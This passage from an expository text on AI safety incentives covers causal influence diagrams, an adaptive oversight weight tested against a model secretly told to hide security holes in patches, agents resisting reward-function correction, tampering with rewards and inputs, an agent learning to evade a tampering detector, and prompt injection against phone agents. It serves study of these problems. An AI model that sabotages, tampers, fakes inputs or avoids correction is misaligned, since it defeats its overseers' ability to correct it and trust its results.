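where $U$ is the main agent's own rating. The penalty filters the agent's proposals at the moment of choice and doesn't alter what training rewarded, so an agent with a bad incentive keeps it.

Their answer to the problem of the weight is to adjust it continually. After each action the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and sets

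$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate of bad outcomes that the user will tolerate and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. The weight goes up after a failure and drifts down after safe actions. If the fallback is always harmless and every other action carries some penalty, there is a weight $\bar\lambda$ above which the system always chooses the fallback. The average loss up to time $t$ is then at most

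$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1},$$

even if an adversary chooses the situations. With $\bar\lambda = 3$, $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.3$, the excess over $\alpha$ after 300 actions is at most 11/300, or 3.7 percentage points.

Overman and Bayati tried this on 300 real software issues. For each issue, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security hole in the most thorough one. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch. Without oversight, the system chose a sabotaged patch for 55.0% of the issues and solved 29.0%. With a target of 5%, it chose sabotaged patches 5.0% of the time but solved only 14.3% of the issues, barely more than the 12.0% it would have solved by always choosing the minimal patch. The trade-off was much milder in a text adventure game with human-labelled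 ethical violations, where a target of 15% reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing reward.

The method needs a harmless fallback, which a car on a motorway doesn't have, and it needs someone or something to report each loss soon afterwards. It also controls an average over many actions, which Overman and Bayati say makes it less suitable for very rare catastrophes. If an agent deletes a production database, for example, the weight goes up only after the database is gone.

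## Causal diagrams and four tests for incentives, from 2019

A causal influence diagram lets a designer rule out many incentives without knowing any probabilities. The designer draws which variables affect which, then marks what the agent decides and what it earns reward for. Testing a side-effect penalty in a gridworld takes much more work, because the designer has to write down every rule of the gridworld and train an agent in it. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues published diagram-based tests for two incentives, and by 2021 there were tests for four. They cover what an agent has reason to learn, respond to, control in principle and influence in practice.

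### From causal graphs to agents

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, with no loops. This theory builds on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. In one of his examples, a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm leads a security company to call. To turn the graph into a model, one adds the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any combination of values for all the variables.

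An intervention sets a variable from outside. Setting off the alarm by hand, written do(alarm = on), replaces whatever normally determines the alarm and removes the arrows pointing into it. An intervention affects only what lies downstream, so the company still calls, but the call is no longer a sign of a burglar. Someone who only hears the alarm does have reason to suspect a burglar, because an observation can carry information about what lies upstream as well as downstream.

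A causal influence diagram adds two kinds of node. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, so the model leaves its value open. A utility node holds a number the agent tries to maximize. An arrow from a variable into a decision is called an information link, because the agent sees that variable before choosing. Once someone picks a policy, the decision has a rule like every other variable, and the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model.

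Everitt and colleagues use the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit:

$$\text{race}\to\text{high school}\to\text{education}\to\text{grade}\to\text{accuracy}\leftarrow\text{predicted grade}$$

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility. The predictor sees each applicant's high school and gender, so the diagram has two information links into the predicted grade. In this imaginary group of students, race affects grades only through the choice of school, and gender doesn't affect them.

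Some questions about incentives concern a single case, such as whether an applicant's predicted grade would have been different if the applicant had been of another race. Probabilities alone aren't enough to answer such questions, so a structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim") makes every variable except the decision a fixed function of its direct causes and its own random input. The random inputs, together written $\varepsilon$, stand for everything the diagram leaves out, such as where a family lived. To answer the question about the applicant, one keeps the applicant's $\varepsilon$, changes the race, and recalculates everything downstream. $D(\varepsilon)$ denotes the original decision, and $D_x(\varepsilon)$ denotes the decision after setting variable $X$ to $x$. The statistician Philip Dawid had proposed a similar model in 2002.

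### Tracing information through the graph

An observation can help an agent only if it carries information about the utility that the agent doesn't already have. A criterion called d-separation checks this on the graph. Information can travel along a path in either direction, whichever way the arrows point, unless something on the path blocks it. There are three patterns to look for:

- In a chain, such as burglar → alarm → call, information passes until someone knows the middle variable. If you already know that the alarm rang, the call tells you nothing more about burglars.
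- In a fork, such as step count ← physical activity → fitness, information also passes until someone knows the middle variable, here the common cause.
- In a collider, such as burglar → alarm ← earthquake, the rule is reversed. Burglars and earthquakes have nothing to do with each other until you know that the alarm rang. After that, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. Knowing a consequence of the alarm, such as the call, has the same effect.

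If every path between two variables is blocked, the variables are independent in every model with that graph. If any path is open, they are dependent in at least one such model.

In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues apply this to a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. It can't measure physical activity directly, but it sees a step count and a walking distance estimated from the step count:

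$$\text{fitness}\leftarrow\text{physical activity}\to\text{step count}\to\text{walking distance}$$

The recommended calorie intake also affects fitness. To test an observation, one treats the decision and all the other observations as known. The path from the step count back through physical activity to fitness is open, so the step count can help. The known step count blocks the path from the walking distance to fitness. The walking distance estimate therefore adds nothing, and the designer can delete its information link to the decision.

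Deleting every useless information link produces the minimal reduction of the diagram. There is always an optimal policy that uses only the remaining links, and most of the later proofs rely on this.

In the grade predictor, the link from gender is removed because both paths from gender to accuracy are blocked. The first runs through the predicted grade, which blocks it because it is known. The second runs from gender to the predicted grade, back to the high school, and then through education and grade to accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so knowing it lets information through, but the high school is also known and blocks the path. The link from the high school stays because nothing blocks the path from high school through education and grade to accuracy.

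### Value of information

A variable $X$ has value of information if the agent could do better by seeing it before deciding. Let $V^*_{X\to D}$ be the best achievable expected utility with an information link from $X$ to the decision $D$, and $V^*_{X\not\to D}$ the best without one. The condition is

$$V^*_{X\to D} > V^*_{X\not\to D}.$$

The value of the information is the difference between the two, as with the umbrella forecast. Suppose the university takes half its students from each of two schools, that 80% of students from the first and 20% from the second earn a high grade, and that the predictor scores 1 for a correct guess of "high" or "low". It scores 0.8 on average if it sees the school and 0.5 if it doesn't, so the value of information is 0.3.

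The definition also covers variables that the agent doesn't see. Education has potential value of information for the predictor, which may therefore infer it from the school. If the real system allows observations that the diagram omits, the agent may also find a way to observe such a variable directly, as a poker player might sneak a glance at an opponent's cards. The definition excludes anything downstream of the decision, since a link from there back to the decision would create a loop.

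The graphical criterion is to add the link from $X$ to $D$ and check whether $X$ is d-separated from the utility the agent can affect, given the decision and the other observations. If it is, $X$ has no value of information in any model with that graph. This half of the result, soundness, dates from the 1990s. It holds because $X$ then carries no further information about the utility, so each decision's expected utility is the same for every value of $X$ and the agent can ignore $X$.

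Completeness, the claim that the criterion rules out everything the graph allows it to rule out, took longer to prove. An open path guarantees that the utility depends on $X$ in some model, but that dependence may be useless for choosing a decision. For example, if the utility is $X + D$, $X$ changes the total but never changes which decision is best. According to Everitt and colleagues, an attempted proof from 1999 failed to deal with this problem. They prove completeness by constructing, for any open path, a model in which the agent needs $X$.

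The model uses coins that land +1 or −1. The agent earns $S \times D$, where $S$ is a hidden coin, so it does best when $D$ matches $S$. On a path without colliders, $X$ equals $S$. If there is a collider, $X$ is a second coin, and the collider is +1 if the two coins agree and −1 if they differ. Neither observation alone gives any information about $S$, but their product equals $S$. Without $X$, the agent's expected utility drops from 1 to 0. Longer paths need more coins, but the argument is the same. Two other groups independently found the same completeness result in 2020.

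### Response incentives and unfair predictions

An agent's decision can also depend on variables the agent doesn't observe. A policy responds to $X$ if some intervention on $X$ would change the decision in at least one possible case, that is, if $D_x(\varepsilon) \ne D(\varepsilon)$ for some $x$ and $\varepsilon$. There is a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to $X$.

With the numbers above, the optimal predictor guesses "high" for students from the first school and "low" for the rest. Some students would have gone to the other school if their race had been different, and the predictor would then have made a different guess about them. So there is a response incentive on race, even though race is not an input to the predictor.

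A graph is compatible with a response incentive on $X$ exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from $X$ to the decision. Soundness holds because some optimal policy uses only the links that remain in the reduction. If no directed path leads from $X$ to the decision through those links, changing $X$ cannot change what that policy does. To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues reuse the coins and let $X$ control the message about the coin, where 1 passes the message on and 0 erases it. An optimal agent earns 1 when the message arrives. When the message is erased, the agent's decisions could match the coin only by luck, so at least some of them must change.

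Race has such a path, through the high school. Gender does not, because the reduction has removed its only link to the predicted grade.

The test matters for fairness because of a standard that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute $A$, such as race, if

$$\Pr(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathrm{pa}^D, a) = \Pr(D = d \mid \mathrm{pa}^D, a)$$

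for every decision $d$, everything the policy might observe ($\mathrm{pa}^D$) and every pair of values $a$ and $a'$. In other words, changing someone's race, with all its consequences, would leave the chances of each decision the same. Kusner and colleagues showed that a policy can be unfair in this sense only if the attribute lies upstream of the decision. Both race and gender do in the grade predictor, so a badly trained predictor could be unfair about either.

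Everitt and colleagues also proved that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair if and only if there is a response incentive on the attribute. To see why, suppose some optimal policy is fair. It may choose at random, but because it is fair, changing race doesn't change the list of decisions it might take. A second policy that always takes the first decision on the list is also optimal and never responds to race, so there is no response incentive. Conversely, an optimal policy that never responds to race is fair. Under the university's objective, every optimal policy is therefore unfair about race, but at least one is fair about gender.

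Hiding the high school from the predictor removes the path from race to the prediction, but accuracy falls from 80% to 50% in the example. It also gives race a value of information that it lacked while the predictor could see the school. If a variable that race affects, such as a postcode, is later added to the data, the predictor will have an incentive to use it.

Counterfactual fairness may also be too strict. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) discuss a system that predicts car accidents from people's addresses. Race influences where people live, which influences how many of their accidents enter the records, but an address is arguably reasonable to use. Carey, Langlois and colleagues suggest that a system has an incentive to be unfair only if the sensitive attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. Race has no value of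 information once the system knows the address, so by this criterion the accident predictor has no incentive to be unfair.

The 2019 paper bases its case for looking at information on a dispute over admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women had a lower admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. It compares two hypothetical universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department. One does so to fill each department to the right size. The other wants fewer women, so it admits fewer people to the departments women prefer. The path from gender to admission is the same in both, but only the second university would gain from knowing an applicant's gender. An outsider might not be able to tell the two apart, but someone training a machine-learning system knows its objective.

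However, the grade predictor also passes this combined standard, because race adds no information once the school is known. Counterfactual fairness counts the predictor as unfair. The graph makes this disagreement precise, but whether a school is a legitimate reason for treating applicants differently is a moral question.

### Value of control

The other two tests concern influence. Everitt and colleagues illustrate them with a system that chooses posts to show to a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want the system to use polarising content to make the user more predictable.

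A small version needs only three variables. The post $D$ is neutral (0) or provocative (1). The user's opinion $O$ afterwards equals $D$. The expected number of clicks is

$$U = 0.4 + 0.3\,O - 0.1\,D.$$

A provocative post is slightly off-putting in itself, but it turns the user into someone who clicks more. The neutral post yields a reward of 0.4 and the provocative one 0.6, so the optimal policy is to show the provocative post.

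A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by also choosing how that variable behaves:

$$\max_{\pi,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{g}] > \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[U],$$

where $g$ is any new rule for $X$ that uses the same direct causes as the old one. If the recommender could set the user's opinion to 1 directly, it would show the neutral post and earn 0.7. Opinion therefore has a value of control of 0.1.

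Because control can follow any rule, not just set a fixed value, an agent can value control over something for the information it would provide as well as for its direct effect on the utility. In the calorie example, fixing the step count at 8,000 every day would be useless, but new firmware that made the count more accurate would be useful.

The graphical criterion is a directed path from $X$ to a utility node in the minimal reduction. Without such a path, $X$ could matter only through observations that an optimal policy can ignore, so no new rule for $X$ would help. If there is a path, the completeness proof gives a model for each of the two reasons for wanting control. If the path avoids the decision, $X$ is normally 0 and every later variable on the path copies it, so setting $X$ to 1 adds 1 to the utility. If the path goes through the decision, $X$ is the switch in the coin model, which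 is normally off. Turning it on restores the message and raises the expected utility from 0 to 1.

### Instrumental control incentives

In the full version of the recommender, the user's original opinions also have value of control. They affect clicks, so the system would do better if the user had started with different opinions. But those opinions were formed before the system chose anything, so it cannot change them.

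An instrumental control incentive requires both that $X$ matters to the utility and that the decision can affect $X$. It relies on a two-stage "what if" question: what would the utility be if the agent kept its actual decision, but $X$ took the value it would have had under another decision $d$? Written $U_{X_d}$, this quantity isolates the part of the decision's effect that runs through $X$. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and some alternative $d$,

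$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \ne \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D].$$

In the small recommender, the best choice is $D = 1$, which gives 0.6 expected clicks. If the system still shows the provocative post but the user's opinion stays as it would have been after the neutral one, the expected clicks are 0.4 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.3. The two numbers differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion. With the opinion fixed at 0, the neutral post would be the better choice, at 0.4, so the provocative post is the best choice only because it changes the user's opinion.

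An instrumental control incentive means that the agent's choice affects its utility through the user's opinion. The agent won't necessarily push that opinion in the direction the designers fear, or push it at all. Suppose the provocative post is so off-putting that the last term is −0.5 instead of −0.1. The neutral post then earns 0.4 and the provocative post 0.2, so an optimal system leaves the user's opinion alone. The definition still applies, because a neutral post shown to a user with the provoked opinion would earn 0.7.

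The criterion, the simplest of the four, is a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. If the decision can't reach $X$, then $X_d$ is the same as $X$, and if $X$ can't reach the utility, changing $X$ doesn't affect it. The proof of completeness has each variable along the path copy the one before it, so that the utility equals the decision. The agent then chooses 1 and earns 1, but would earn 0 if $X$ behaved as it does after a choice of 0.

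The definition excludes side effects, even those common to all optimal policies. Later work covers these with impact incentives. The definition does suggest a fix for the recommender. The designers can't stop posts from affecting opinions, but they can reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The path through the changed opinions then no longer reaches the utility. Researchers later generalised this approach as path-specific objectives.

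The table applies the four criteria to the full versions of both examples. In the full recommender, the system sees a model of the user's original opinions before it chooses.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| Race | No | Possible | Possible | No |
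| Gender | No | No | No | No |
| Education | Possible | No | Possible | No |
| Original opinions | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| Changed opinions | Not defined | No | Possible | Possible |

### Why the 2019 version changed

The 2019 paper had only two of these concepts, under different names. It called positive value of information an "observation incentive" and positive value of control an "intervention incentive". Carey and colleagues objected that these names implied that agents had incentives to do things they could not do. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. A pilot would have an observation incentive for the plane's altitude even if the altimeter were broken beyond repair. Neither fact helps predict what the program or the pilot will do.

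One application in the 2019 paper is a question-answering system that earns reward for correct forecasts, such as next week's share price. People who read the forecast trade on it, so the system can earn reward by making a self-fulfilling prophecy. To prevent this, Stuart Armstrong had proposed tossing a biased coin for each question. If it lands heads, people read the answer and the reward is 0 whatever happens. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later sets the reward by comparing the answer with the actual price.

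The state of the world can't affect the reward after heads, and the answer can't affect the world after tails. After tails there is still an intervention incentive on the world, because a path runs from the world to the reward, so Everitt and colleagues had to add that the system couldn't act on it. An instrumental control incentive needs a path from the answer through the world to the reward. Neither case has one, so the newer test gives the right result without that remark.

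Carey and colleagues introduced the response incentive and a "control incentive", which became the instrumental control incentive in 2021. The 2021 paper also kept the two older concepts, under their traditional names from decision analysis. The researchers' website, Causal Incentives, lists both earlier papers as superseded.

### What a graph cannot settle

The tests give a definite answer only when they rule an incentive out. Otherwise they show that some model with the same graph has the incentive, though the system being studied may not. Suppose 80% of students from the first school and 60% from the second earn high grades. The school still affects grades, and the graph is unchanged. But the best guess is now "high" for everyone, so the school has no value of information and there is no response incentive on race.

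How often this happens is an open question. For ordinary dependence between variables, Christopher Meek proved in 1995 that if a path is open, almost every choice of probabilities makes the variables dependent. The 2019 paper suggested that his result could probably be adapted to incentives, and *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) still listed this as future work. The example of the two schools suggests that a simple adaptation would not work, because any two percentages on the same side of 50 remove the incentive, and such pairs are not rare.

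The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. It looks the same whether a changed opinion adds 0.3 clicks or 0.0003. A designer who needs to know which of two conflicting incentives will outweigh the other has to add numbers.

The arrows have to be right, too, and data alone may not show which way they point. If someone drew the arrow between race and high school backwards, the diagram would still fit the same statistics. But race would then have no directed path to the predicted grade, and the test would wrongly rule out a response incentive. Designers often know the arrows that matter most, because they chose what the system sees and what it is rewarded for. Carey notes that the tests are most useful when people know enough to draw the graph but don't have enough experimental data to measure unfairness directly.

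A correct account of a system's mechanism can still leave open what to treat as its utility. Carey gives the example of a system that always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Its influence on the next state can be a means of earning more reward if its utility is the reward, but is only a by-product if its utility is the Q-value, even though the machine and its behaviour are identical in both cases. Finding the right diagram and extending the tests to several decisions both became research problems.

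Finally, the absence of an incentive on one variable offers little protection if another variable is a proxy for it. Carey and colleagues raise this problem for the repaired recommender. If the click-prediction model were trained on users whose opinions had shifted as they read, its predictions would include the effect of the shift, and the system would again have an incentive to choose the posts that cause it. They suggest training the model on users who have each seen only one post.

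### Software, and agents that draw their own diagrams

Checking every path by hand soon becomes tedious. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) is a Python library from the Causal Incentives project for building and analysing these diagrams. It can compute optimal policies, work out the effects of interventions and check the graphical criteria automatically.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, used PyCID to have language-model agents draw a diagram of their own task before acting. The model receives the user's instruction and a list of available actions, then adds nodes and arrows by calling functions built on the library. It labels each utility node as helpfulness or safety, and a checking function looks for loops and disconnected parts. The finished diagram goes into the agent's prompt as text, with an instruction to work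 out which node the agent has reached and what each action would lead to. The agent can revise the diagram after every step.

They tested the method on models from 2024. On 35 risky tasks on a simulated Android phone, an agent based on GPT-4o refused 80% of the time using the method, 54 percentage points more than with a prompt that told it to consider safety first. In one task, a user asked the agent to share the latest text message, which contained a verification code. With the safety prompt, the agent noted that it shouldn't share sensitive information and then shared the message. With the diagram, which included a node for privacy violations, it asked for the user's consent.

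On 4,050 tests involving harmful code, the same model's refusal rate was 47%, up from 31% with a safety prompt, and the attack success rate fell from 54% to 42%. The gain was smaller on AgentHarm, a set of openly harmful requests such as fraud, many of which the agents already refused.

Most of the improvement in the phone tests came from revising the diagram. Without revision, the refusal rate was 37%. An instruction to follow a friend's suggestion looks harmless until the agent opens the messages and finds that the friend is planning a burglary. In the coding tests, the danger was usually visible from the start, and revision made almost no difference.

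The method roughly tripled the cost of each action. On harmless phone tasks, completion rates fell by up to 14 percentage points for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mainly because the agents asked permission before reading text messages. Performance also fell on AgentHarm's harmless tasks, but Hahm and colleagues defend some of the agents' refusals on these tasks, which include buying distilled water on the dark web.

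These agents use their diagrams as a structured list of what might go wrong, without applying the four tests to them. The experiments don't separate the benefit of the causal arrows from that of keeping such a list up to date. The quality of the diagram depends on the model that draws it. In ten tasks where a message or post contained hidden malicious instructions, the GPT-4o agent avoided the harm in seven when it used a diagram, compared with one under the safety prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved only from none to one, and Qwen2.5-72B stayed at three. When those two models revised their diagrams, they sometimes added incorrect nodes in response to the attacker's instructions.

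## Incentives to tamper with the reward, from 2019

When the robot in the vase room touches the sensor cable, it earns its 10 points without crossing the room. In 2019 Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter began to analyse this kind of behaviour with causal influence diagrams. The full version of their work, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), examines when an agent has reason to interfere with the process that computes its reward, and which design changes remove that reason.

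The analysis treats the reward function as a physical thing, usually a program on a nearby computer that receives information about the world and returns a number. An agent can tamper with the reward in two ways. Reward function tampering changes the program, or the feedback and updates that shape it. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use it to rewrite the score. Input tampering changes the information that reaches the program. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and stop driving. The reward program would still run as written, but it would receive a false position.

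An agent can also earn unintended reward without tampering. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to go round in circles collecting boosts instead of finishing the course. Its designers had chosen to reward boosts, and the game counted them correctly. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this reward gaming in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The remedies for tampering don't help with it, because they protect the reward function whether or not it is well written.

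What counts as tampering depends on what the designers intended. A robot that turns its head changes its reward function's input, but designers expect that. If it holds a photograph of a clean room in front of its camera, the camera still records what is in front of it, but the image no longer shows whether the actual room is clean. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering by the link between the input and the facts that matter for the task.

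### Two paths to the same reward

Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in force at step $t$, so that an ordinary agent receives $R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ in state $S_t$. Its first action, $A_1$, can affect the next reward along two paths:

$$A_1\to S_2\to R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2.$$

The agent changes the world along the first path and its own reward function along the second. Under the criterion for instrumental control incentives, the second path makes an incentive to tamper possible but not certain, since an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward for everything has no reason to change it.

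Everitt, Kumar and Hutter illustrated the problem with a gridworld modelled on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where the rules are set by words on the board that the player can push. At first, the rules reward the agent for bringing diamonds to a goal area, which is what the user wants. Suppose the board holds 2 diamonds and 5 rocks, each delivery counts for 1 point, and moves carry no penalty. The agent scores 2 by delivering the diamonds, but it can score 5 by first pushing a word so that the rule rewards rocks instead. An ordinary agent changes the rule and delivers the rocks, so the user gets no diamonds.

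Current-reward-function optimisation removes the second path. At step $k$, the agent judges all its plans by the reward function in force at that step, so that

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The plan to change the rule ends with 5 rocks and no diamonds in the goal area. The current function counts diamonds, so it gives this plan 0 and the honest plan 2, and the agent does not change the words. The agent would score higher if the current function counted rocks, but it cannot change that function, $\Theta_1$, because $\Theta_1$ comes before $A_1$.

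Jürgen Schmidhuber had used the idea in his design for a program that rewrites its own code. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied it with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a command that replaces its goal with one that is always satisfied. The agent should send the command if it evaluates the future by whatever goal it will have then, but it has no reason to if it uses its present goal, since sending the command doesn't help it win games.

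This method needs a reward function that can give the reward for a hypothetical state, whereas an ordinary agent only needs to receive a number after each step. In an experiment, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter trained one value estimate for rocks and another for diamonds, and let the current wording of the rule determine which one the agent maximised. The ordinary agent quickly learned to change the rule, while the agent using this method didn't change it and collected far more diamonds.

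### Why a loyal agent may resist correction

Sometimes the reward function is wrong from the start and the user needs to change it. In the 2021 version of the gridworld, the function mistakenly rewards rocks. When the agent passes a user standing in its way, the user corrects the function to reward diamonds instead.

Keep the 5 rocks and 2 diamonds, and consider an agent that foresees the effect of this correction. If it walks around the user, it will deliver 5 rocks, which its current function values at 5. If it passes the user, it will later collect diamonds, which its current function values at 0. It therefore avoids the user. The incentive comes from a longer path,

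$$A_1\to\Theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3,$$

on which the original function $\Theta_1$ still determines the final reward. The agent has reason to preserve its reward function because a new one would change its own later actions. This is the drive to protect one's goals that Omohundro had described informally.

An agent can also ignore this effect and plan as if it would keep collecting rocks even if its reward function changed. It then has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past, receives the correction and collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this design TI-ignoring, and the design that accounts for the effect TI-considering. TI stands for time-inconsistency, the change of plan that follows a change of reward function.

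An agent that ignores the effect may push rocks into the goal area and later have to clear them out, and it does nothing to protect its reward function from accidents. The 2016 paper had treated such ignorance as a fault, concluding that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current goal. By 2021 the recommendation depended on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. Designers who doubt their first attempt at a reward function have good reason to choose the agent that lets them fix it.

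Standard algorithms already differ in how they respond to interruptions. Q-learning estimates the value of an action assuming optimal actions afterwards, whereas a related algorithm called Sarsa learns from the action that actually follows. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that one generalisation of Sarsa eventually behaves like Q-learning, so an algorithm's family isn't enough to predict its response. Shutdown raises the same issue, but a separate theory covers it.

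Both designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that each reward depends on the state and not on later reward functions. These assumptions appear in the diagram as missing arrows. The first would fail if agents could read each other's reward functions. An agent might then change its own to convince others that it will cooperate. The TI-considering agent also needs its reward function to carry no information about the world. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

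### Rewards that are still being learned

Writing a good reward function by hand is hard, so developers often train one from human feedback. An agent that acts during this training can influence which reward function it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child choosing between banking and medicine, who asks one parent and adopts the answer as a goal. Success is worth 10 points to an aspiring banker and 1 to an aspiring doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask. Even if asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either goal, it still yields 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 for asking the father.

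Armstrong and colleagues call this process riggable. A process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the agent's choice of policy does not affect the average reward function it will end up with. They proved that the reward functions in any riggable process can be relabelled so that the optimal agent chooses a plan that is certain to be worse than another under every one of them.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can change the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The goal is still a white victory half the time, so the process is unriggable. But the agent has an incentive to change the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

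The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means the learned reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. If the parents always agree, the child's question only reveals which career they favour.

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. Until the agent asked a parent, its reward function was an equal mixture of the reward functions for the two careers. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to go straight for the money without asking. This earned it an apparent reward of $\tfrac12\times10-0.1=4.9$, but only −0.1 under the doctor's reward function.

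Direct learning is one of two ways to make such a process uninfluenceable. The agent treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and people's feedback as evidence about it. Tampering with the feedback can't change that fact, so under assumptions like those above the agent only has reason to make the feedback more informative. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, it goes to the user as soon as it can. However, the designer has to specify how feedback relates to what people want. The agent can't learn this from data, because it never observes the intended rewards. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. The agent's desire for information can also be dangerous. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

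The second approach uses a counterfactual. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with a reward function written on a note in an envelope. If an agent is told to follow whatever is on the note in an hour, it can write the note itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told to follow what would have been on the note had nobody switched the agent on. In general, the agent adopts the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. On the career grid, where the default policy was to ask the mother, this agent went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

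To work this out, the agent needs to learn what causes people's feedback, and those causes must work the same way in the imagined case. The agent may also ignore a real correction that people would not have made in that case, such as one prompted by its own mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so an uninfluenceable one needs a lot of careful specification in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent ignore the possibility of changes to the learning process itself, which would let people replace a faulty process without the agent resisting.

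### Separating the question from the action

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a simpler remedy for agents that learn from a supervisor's ratings of their actions. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

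Suppose one available action presses a button that adds 100 to any rating. In ordinary training, the agent comes to favor whatever it was doing when the rating rose, so it learns to press the button. With decoupling, the extra 100 goes to whichever action the agent asked about, and pressing the button doesn't affect which action that is.

The proof follows the same reasoning. Let $k$ be the action that the agent asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ its true rating and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. The average change to the policy's parameters is proportional to

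$$\mathbb E\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb E[c]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big],$$

where $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ is the direction that makes $k$ more likely. The two factors in the last term separate because the agent draws its actions independently. The final factor is zero, since the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1 and cannot all rise together. Tampering therefore has no effect on the average update.

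Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The world stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agents can push. The table gives the results after training, averaged over two runs.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
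| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with rewards it cannot tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent sometimes bumped into the blocks by accident, so 6% is about the best to expect. The detector had worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to tamper without setting it off. Much of the improvement came from approval alone. Agents that maximise only their next rating tampered when they came across the blocks but didn't go looking for them. Later work on this kind of short-sighted training includes a method called MONA.

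The guarantee assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating in a given state. If an agent persuaded its user to prefer flattery, ratings would rise more for flattering actions than for others, and decoupling would not cancel the difference. The supervisor must also be able to judge an action's long-term consequences. In the experiment, a network trained on the true rewards made these judgments.

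### False inputs

Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't prevent input tampering. In a third version of the gridworld, the agent and its reward function see only four squares at a time, and the reward is the number of diamonds they see in the goal area. On certain squares, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. Four pictures are worth 4 points, whereas two real diamonds are worth 2. The current reward function counts the pictures too, so it favours the plan to use them. The incentive runs along the path

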